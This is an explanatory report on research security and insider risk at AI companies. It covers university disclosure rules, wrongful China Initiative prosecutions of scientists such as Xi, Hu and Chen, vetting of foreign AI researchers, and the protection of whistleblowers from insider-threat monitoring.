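The witnesses had worked for presidents of both parties, so their agreement that AI companies need more protection is hard to dismiss as partisan. Their proposals were less developed than their warnings. More counterintelligence officers would help only if companies told them about suspicious approaches, and preventing chip smuggling would not stop an engineer from passing on training methods.

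### Research-security rules for universities

Research security means the rules and practices that protect research, mainly at universities, from covert foreign collection or influence. Universities publish most of their results, so American rules rely heavily on disclosure by researchers. Under NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum of January 2021, researchers who apply for federal grants must declare other funding, foreign posts and any contracts with foreign talent programmes. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must have a security programme that covers cybersecurity, foreign travel, training and export controls. The White House science office set common standards in July 2024 and left each funding agency to apply them.

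The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign" talent programmes from federally funded projects. These are programmes linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that impose terms such as secrecy or the unauthorised transfer of inventions. The act also requires security training, which the Energy Department introduced for grant applicants in May 2025 and the National Science Foundation in October. Officials from both agencies and the National Institutes of Health testified at the House China Select Committee's hearing *Protecting American Innovation, The Federal Research Security Enterprise* on July 15, 2026.

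American officials screen foreign students mainly through visas. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. The government does not publish a list of those institutions, so an applicant may not know that an old university connection will lead to a refusal.

Britain requires foreign postgraduates and, since 2021, foreign researchers to get a government certificate under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they work in fields that could contribute to advanced weapons. Citizens of EU countries, the United States and several other allies are exempt. Security training and checks on foreign partners depend more on official advice and funders' conditions than on a general law. But ministers can block a transfer of technology under the National Security and Investment Act, as they did in 2022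 when the University of Manchester planned to license vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company.

Canada has named about 100 foreign organisations that it is worried about. Since May 2024, its federal research funders have refused grants in listed sensitive fields, including AI, if any researcher on the project is currently affiliated with or funded by one of these organisations. Researchers must confirm that they have no such tie. Canada also offers universities security advice and money for security staff, but it has no training requirement as broad as the American one.

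Canadian researchers can check a partner against Canada's list in minutes, whereas American applicants have to judge whether a contract's terms make it "malign". But an intelligence service can work through a university that Canada has not listed. The British scheme checks people before they start, but it delays honest students. Disclosure rules, like companies' conflict-of-interest declarations, miss people who lie. None of the three countries has published good evidence of how much theft its rules prevent.

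### Should AI companies have the same duties as defence contractors?

University grant rules no longer apply to a doctoral student who takes a job at OpenAI. However, an American company that handles classified information must appoint a security officer, run an insider-threat programme and report suspicious contacts to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). DCSA inspects the company, and its counterintelligence staff provide briefings and advice. AI companies have these duties only if they do classified work, so a team that does none is not required to report a suspicious contact.

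Supporters of extending the system can point out that no company can match a state's resources. A company may also spend less on security than the public would want, because stolen models could harm many people other than its shareholders. A duty to report approaches would also produce better figures on honey traps than one Google employee's estimate.

The system's record raises doubts about extending it to AI companies. According to DiMolfetta, American officials have several times concluded that China stole sensitive national security information, notably data on military aircraft. DCSA is already far behind on its inspections, and adding AI companies could leave fewer inspectors for each company. Clearance rules would also shut out many of the companies' foreign researchers.

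Government help could also bring government control. Besides offering protection, NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to disable or materially change an AI system used for national security without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former officials Nguyen and Horowitz connect these terms with Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Nguyen sees the security partnerships as one of the incentives that give the government influence over companies whose technology it can't build itself, and wants Congress to set the limits. Horowitz asks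 how the United States would benefit from losing one of the world's leading AI companies as a supplier.

Section 4(c) of the memorandum does not make security help conditional on a company's contract terms, and agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year to the termination rule, including for sharing threat intelligence. But a company that relied on the government to vet its staff would find it harder to refuse the government's other requests. Companies may also face conflicting demands. Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?* argues that an executive order in early June tells them to strengthen their security while NSPM-11 presses them to deliver new models quickly.

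Employees would have less protection than their companies. American courts rarely review the merits of security clearance denials, so an engineer who failed government vetting might lose their career over evidence that neither they nor their employer could see. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties.

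The case for sharing intelligence with AI companies is much stronger than the case for letting the state decide whom they employ. Congress could require the companies to report suspected approaches by foreign intelligence services without adopting the rest of the contractor system. Agencies would then learn which teams those services were pursuing. The law would also need to protect the people who report approaches.

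## Wrongful accusations and the cost to research

Innocent researchers have lost their jobs because of efforts to catch spies, and the best evidence comes from American universities. From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme meant to stop the theft of American technology for China's benefit. Several of its cases against professors collapsed, as earlier ones had. AI companies now employ many people with the same kinds of ties to China as those professors.

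### From a suspicion to a lost job

Investigators often begin with something legal, such as a part-time post at a Chinese university or an application to a talent programme. They have some reason to examine such ties, since the MSS officer Xu Yanjun used lecture invitations to reach engineers. But many honest scientists have similar ties and spies are rare, so nearly everyone identified this way is innocent.

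Agents may then question colleagues, read emails and copy the researcher's laptop. If they find no spying, they may still find a mistake on a form, such as a Chinese grant missing from an American grant application. Prosecutors can charge the omission as a false statement, or as wire fraud on the theory that the researcher got the American grant by deceiving the funding agency. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, five more than economic espionage.

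The FBI often needs records from a researcher's university, so the university learns of the suspicion early and may suspend the researcher long before a trial. Students move to other laboratories and grants lapse, and an acquittal two years later does not bring them back.

Many researchers lose their jobs without being charged with a crime. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, asked universities to look into scientists who might have hidden foreign ties. Science magazine reported that by early 2023 the NIH had raised concerns about 246 people, 103 of whom had lost their jobs. About four in five of the 246 were Asian. Some of the 103 had certainly broken the rules, but in most cases no court examined the evidence.

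### Xiaoxing Xi, Anming Hu and Gang Chen

In May 2015, armed FBI agents arrested Temple University physics chair Xiaoxing Xi at his home in the Philadelphia area. Prosecutors accused him of wire fraud, claiming he had shared the design of a "pocket heater", a device used to make superconducting films, with colleagues in China. Other physicists, including one of the pocket heater's inventors, explained that his emails were about a different device, and prosecutors dropped the case that September. By then Xi had lost his position as chair.

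Gorski and Toomey (2021), civil-liberties lawyers who have represented Xi in a lawsuit against the government, call the case one of the most striking examples of a prosecution based on incorrect facts. They are not neutral, but the government dropped the charges, which supports their view. Xi was arrested more than three years before the China Initiative began, so ending that programme could not by itself prevent a similar mistake.

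Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian, researched nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee. An FBI agent opened an investigation after an online search turned up what looked like a link to a Chinese talent programme. Agents followed Hu for almost two years without finding any spying. In February 2020 prosecutors charged him with hiding his part-time post at a Beijing university from NASA, which by law cannot pay for joint work with Chinese institutions. His university suspended and later dismissed him.

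At the trial in June 2021, the agent admitted wrongly linking Hu to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September the judge acquitted Hu "on all charges in the indictment" (ruling quoted in LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted*, 2021). The judge found no evidence that Hu had meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The university later gave Hu his job back.

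Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had his employer's support when he was prosecuted. Yu (2024), in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, recounts that prosecutors accused Chen of failing to disclose his ties to China in grant applications, and charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and lying to a federal agent. MIT paid for his defence, and its president said publicly that some of the Chinese money in question had gone to the university under an official agreement, not to Chen.

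A court dismissed the case on January 20, 2022, a year after Chen's arrest. Prosecutors conceded they could no longer prove it, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. An Energy Department official had told prosecutors that the form Chen used to apply to the department did not require him to disclose the positions at issue. "You're treated like a spy," Chen said afterwards, although the indictment had not accused him of spying.

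### Who the China Initiative prosecuted

When Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, launched the programme, he said that Chinese economic espionage was increasing rapidly and that "enough is enough". In *Criminalizing China*, Lewis quotes the FBI's director as saying in June 2020 that the bureau had more than 2,000 active investigations linked to the Chinese government. In February he had spoken of about a thousand, but that figure covered only attempted theft of technology. Lewis calls the change a marked increase, though the two figures may not be comparable.

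The Justice Department never defined which cases belonged to the programme, so outsiders had to count them. Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review made the most thorough count in December 2021. They combined the department's list with court records and found 77 cases, with 148 individual defendants. Two days after they sent the department questions, it removed some cases from its list, including several that had ended badly for prosecutors.

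Only about a quarter of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers ordinary theft of trade secrets as well as theft for a foreign state. Nearly a third concerned "research integrity", mostly failures to disclose positions or money from China. The rest included hacking, smuggling and illegal exports.

About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. Many of the others were in China and had never been arrested, and other cases were still open, so the lack of a conviction does not show that they were innocent. Several academics besides the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber pleaded guilty or were convicted by a jury. Song Guo Zheng of Ohio State University, for example, admitted lying about Chinese funding and got 37 months in prison. An April article by the defence news site C4ISRNET (2026) therefore overstates the failures when it says prosecutors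 dropped nearly all of the charges against dozens of scientists. But some convictions were overturned. A Kansas jury found the chemist Feng Tao guilty on four counts in 2022, but the trial judge threw out three and an appeals court overturned the last in 2024.

### Whether prosecutors treated Chinese defendants differently

MIT Technology Review found that 130 of the 148 defendants, or 88%, were of Chinese heritage, including American citizens and people with roots in Taiwan, Hong Kong and South-East Asia. That share alone does not prove discrimination, because a programme about China will mostly find people with ties to China. The Justice Department said in 2020 that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state.

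Failed cases offer a better test, because prosecutors who demand equally strong evidence against everyone should lose or drop roughly the same share of cases in every group. Andrew Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018) used court records to study people charged under the Economic Espionage Act, and classified them by name. The Chinese share of defendants rose from 17% in 1997–2009 to 52% afterwards. Prosecutors never proved espionage or another serious crime against about one in five Chinese defendants, roughly twice the rate for defendants with Western names.

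Kim's result suggests that prosecutors charged Chinese defendants on weaker evidence, but there are other possible explanations. A link to a foreign state is hard to prove even against a real thief, as the ruling that cleared Linwei Ding of economic espionage showed. Names are also an imperfect guide to ancestry and do not show citizenship. A later study used the same method on 384 individual defendants charged up to 2021. Stanford SCCEI's summary of that study, *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, says that the trend towards prosecuting people of Chinese descent accelerated during Trump's first term.

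### Why the Justice Department ended the programme

In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) announced the end of the China Initiative on February 23, 2022, after a review of several months. He said that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the Justice Department's work and described the Chinese government's spying as more brazen than ever. But he said that grouping cases under the China Initiative name had helped to create a "harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard for conduct linked to China, or viewed people with Chinese ties differently. He also acknowledged scientists' complaints that the grant cases had created a chilling atmosphere, and said that losing the trust of Chinese Americans could damage security, since the Chinese government targets them too.

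Olsen acknowledged that people believed the department had discriminated, but did not admit that it had. His changes went beyond the name. Officials in Washington would supervise investigations of academics and ask whether there was evidence of intent, whether the omission mattered and whether the case was connected to national or economic security. Prosecutors would normally not prosecute researchers who corrected their own disclosures and settled the matter with the funding agency. These tests might have stopped the cases against Hu and Chen if officials had applied them earlier.

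Some politicians want to revive the China Initiative. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar programme called the CCP Initiative, after the Chinese Communist Party, but the Senate did not pass it. The Pentagon has since planned to use AI to check the Chinese ties of professors whose research it funds. According to C4ISRNET, some academics fear that the tool will repeat the China Initiative's mistakes by confusing the timing and nature of research partnerships. David Cattler, who led the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency until September 2025, told the site that such software is useful for finding patterns but that human analysts must judge context and intent. Human review can also lead to wrongful accusations, as in Hu's case, which began with a person searching the web.

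### What scientists say they fear

Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona surveyed 1,949 scientists at 83 leading American universities in mid-2021. Among those of Chinese descent, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them, compared with about 9% of the others. Scientists of any background might dislike security rules, so the 9% provides a baseline. But the survey measured what people felt, and most of the 42% would never have been under investigation.

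*Caught in the crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent carried out between December 2021 and March 2022. Some 61% had thought about leaving the United States, and 45% of those who had previously won federal grants now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, recruited the respondents, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. Some who had thought about leaving may also never do so, because moving a family and a laboratory is difficult.

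### How many left

Xie and colleagues also counted actual departures, using the addresses on published papers to find scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. The yearly number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and about two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to China.

Departures rose faster after 2018, but the programme cannot be blamed for all of them. The number had already been growing for years, partly because more Chinese scientists were working in the country. Chinese universities had also begun to offer better jobs, and the pandemic separated people from their families. The data record the date and destination of each move but not the reason for it.

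Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues tried to separate the effect of political tension from such trends in *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024). They used CVs and publication records to compare researchers of Chinese origin with others before and after relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, Chinese students became 16% less likely to start a PhD in the United States, and more went to other English-speaking countries instead. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States fell by 2–6%. The pandemic cannot have caused these changes because it had not yet begun. But the China Initiative began only 14 months before the period ended, so visa rules and general hostility probably explain much of the drop.

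*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers in the United States from 2019 to 2025 and found that 87 had stayed. That is close to the usual long-term rate for Chinese PhD graduates, around 90%. Only ten had gone to Chinese institutions, but even a few departures can be an important loss to a country. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models.

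### Changes in joint research

The number of scientific authors who gave both an American and a Chinese address fell by more than a fifth between 2018 and 2021, according to a search that the publisher Elsevier ran on its database of papers for an analysis published by Nature in May 2022. The number of papers written jointly by people in the two countries fell in 2021, after decades of growth.

Some of the scientists with two addresses may have kept the second post and stopped mentioning it, which would defeat the purpose of the disclosure rules. Others could not travel during the pandemic, and papers published in 2021 often report work done two years earlier. China was also discouraging some foreign ties by then. The fall is consistent with scientists' accounts of fear, but nobody has shown how much of it the prosecutions caused.

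AI companies kept working with Chinese institutions. Microsoft, which has laboratories in China, has shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers since 2018, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). The article also reports that Chinese researchers in the United States are wary of travelling abroad in case American officials refuse to let them back in. Some of their counterparts at DeepSeek and Alibaba need China's permission to leave, so the two groups have fewer and fewer chances to meet.

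### How many AI researchers come from abroad

AI companies do not publish the nationality of their staff. The best data come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors whose papers the conference accepted in 2025. It classed them by where they took their first degree, which misses anyone who left China as a child.

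By that measure, 57% of the authors came from China and 13% from the United States. In 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Carnegie study found that the share had since risen by four percentage points, which would make it about 42%.

Figures for single companies are patchier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) that a leaked list suggested half of the first team at Meta's Superintelligence Lab came from China, and that The Economist found 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. The two figures measure different things. Meta's team was small and made up of star recruits, while a long contributor list like GPT-5's includes many people who are not researchers.

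Ma and Yang found that 69% of the Chinese-trained authors worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. They attribute the rise to a booming job market in China and tighter American visa rules. Experts cautioned in IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) that the effect of the latest visa limits and research cuts may not be visible yet, because many of the authors working in the United States decided to go there years ago.

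### Calls to exclude foreign staff

The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI in October 2026 renewed an older argument about foreign employees. Casiano (2026), in *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*, reported that technology advocacy groups saw foreign nationals at companies such as OpenAI and Google as a national security threat, given the lack of federal oversight. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded instead that companies should tighten controls on what any employee can access.

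Before June 2026, government officials discussed barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order, according to a report by The Information cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). In June, the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic briefly had much the same effect at that company. The department lifted the order on June 30 but could issue a similar one for any future model.

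The security case for excluding foreign employees is strongest for Chinese citizens. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support their country's intelligence work, and China's Ministry of State Security can put pressure on relatives in China. A foreign employee can also go home, beyond the reach of American courts. One person with the right access could copy a model's weights, so supporters of a ban can argue that even a small reduction in risk is worthwhile.

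Like screening by birthplace, which discrimination law forbids, a ban would remove many loyal people and miss disloyal Americans. The main objection is the loss to American companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates, according to Just Security, that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, sees little evidence of new investment large enough to prevent a loss of research capacity.

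Excluded people also take their knowledge with them. The Federation of American Scientists argues that applicants who are denied research grants on security grounds still have their idea, know that it was not rejected on merit, and have a reason to seek money elsewhere, in rare cases from a hostile state. The best-known example of such a loss is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped to found NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. American officials revoked his security clearance in 1950 because they suspected he was a Communist, kept him under partial house arrest, and in 1955 let him leave for China, where he went on to lead the missile programme. Few people are as valuable as Qian was, and some of those turned away would join a company in London or Toronto rather than work for a hostile state.

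### Vetting by access

Just Security proposes screening employees according to what they can access instead of where they are from. Most would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous weapons knowledge would also answer questions about travel, business ties and contacts with certain countries. The few who can copy model weights or switch off safeguards would undergo the most thorough checks. American arms-export rules already include a version of this approach, in which nationality alone does not always bar an employee.

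The approach fits the danger much better than a ban, but it does not remove the problem Hu faced. Regular travel to China and continuing contact with people there are among the signs a company would look for, and almost every Chinese researcher with living parents shows both. A reviewer would have to treat them only as a reason to ask questions. Chinese citizens would still need export licences for some work, and arms rules would bar them from certain weapons tests.

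Just Security also describes a conflict with California law, which gives job applicants the right to see some background reports about them. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a company should not have to share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. One suggested solution is for the government to keep the sensitive evidence and send the company only a recommendation. That would protect its sources, but candidates could not correct errors in evidence they had not seen. Xi cleared his name because he could see which emails the FBI had misread, and physicists could then point out the mistake.

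### When the insider is a whistleblower

Someone preparing to report a danger can look a lot like someone preparing to steal. Both may open files outside their usual work, copy them and contact outsiders. Software such as Google's Facade searches for unusual file access but cannot determine why a safety researcher has been reading another team's test results. In the critical-path model, disputes at work are a warning sign, and an employee whose safety concerns management has ignored will often have had such a dispute.

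Monitoring can also identify whistleblowers. If a confidential test report reaches a regulator or a newspaper, the security team can list everyone who opened it. In a company that tightly restricts access to information, the list may have only a dozen names, and print records or door logs may narrow it to one. An anonymous hotline gives little protection if the document can be traced to its sender in this way.

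Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 shows how hard it can be to distinguish enforcing security from punishing criticism. Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, had sent the board a memo saying that the company's defences against foreign spies were inadequate. OpenAI later investigated him and dismissed him for leaking. He said the leak was a safety planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said he was not dismissed for raising concerns. No court has examined the dispute.

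American law protects only some reports. A 2016 amendment to federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosure to a journalist and does not by itself stop a company from firing the person. Separate laws protect employees who report securities fraud. These help if an AI company has misled its investors about safety, but not if its product is dangerous and it has told investors the truth about it.

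California goes further. Its general whistleblower law forbids employers to punish staff who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or to a manager with power to deal with it. SB 53, the state's law on large AI developers, also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. This protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who found the same danger would have to show a suspected violation to be protected. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to tell the person who made a report each month what they are doing about it.

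Since August 2026, European Union law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. Neither the European nor the Californian rules stop a company from keeping detailed logs, so a whistleblower dismissed for "unusual access" may still have to prove that the real reason was retaliation.

Companies could better protect people who report safety concerns from wrongful accusations without weakening their defences against spies. They could keep the safety hotline's records from the insider-risk team, and require a lawyer or an independent director to approve any search for the source of a safety report. A spy might file such a report as cover, so these measures could not give anyone complete immunity from investigation. The lawyer or director would have to decide whether the security team had evidence of theft apart from the report itself.
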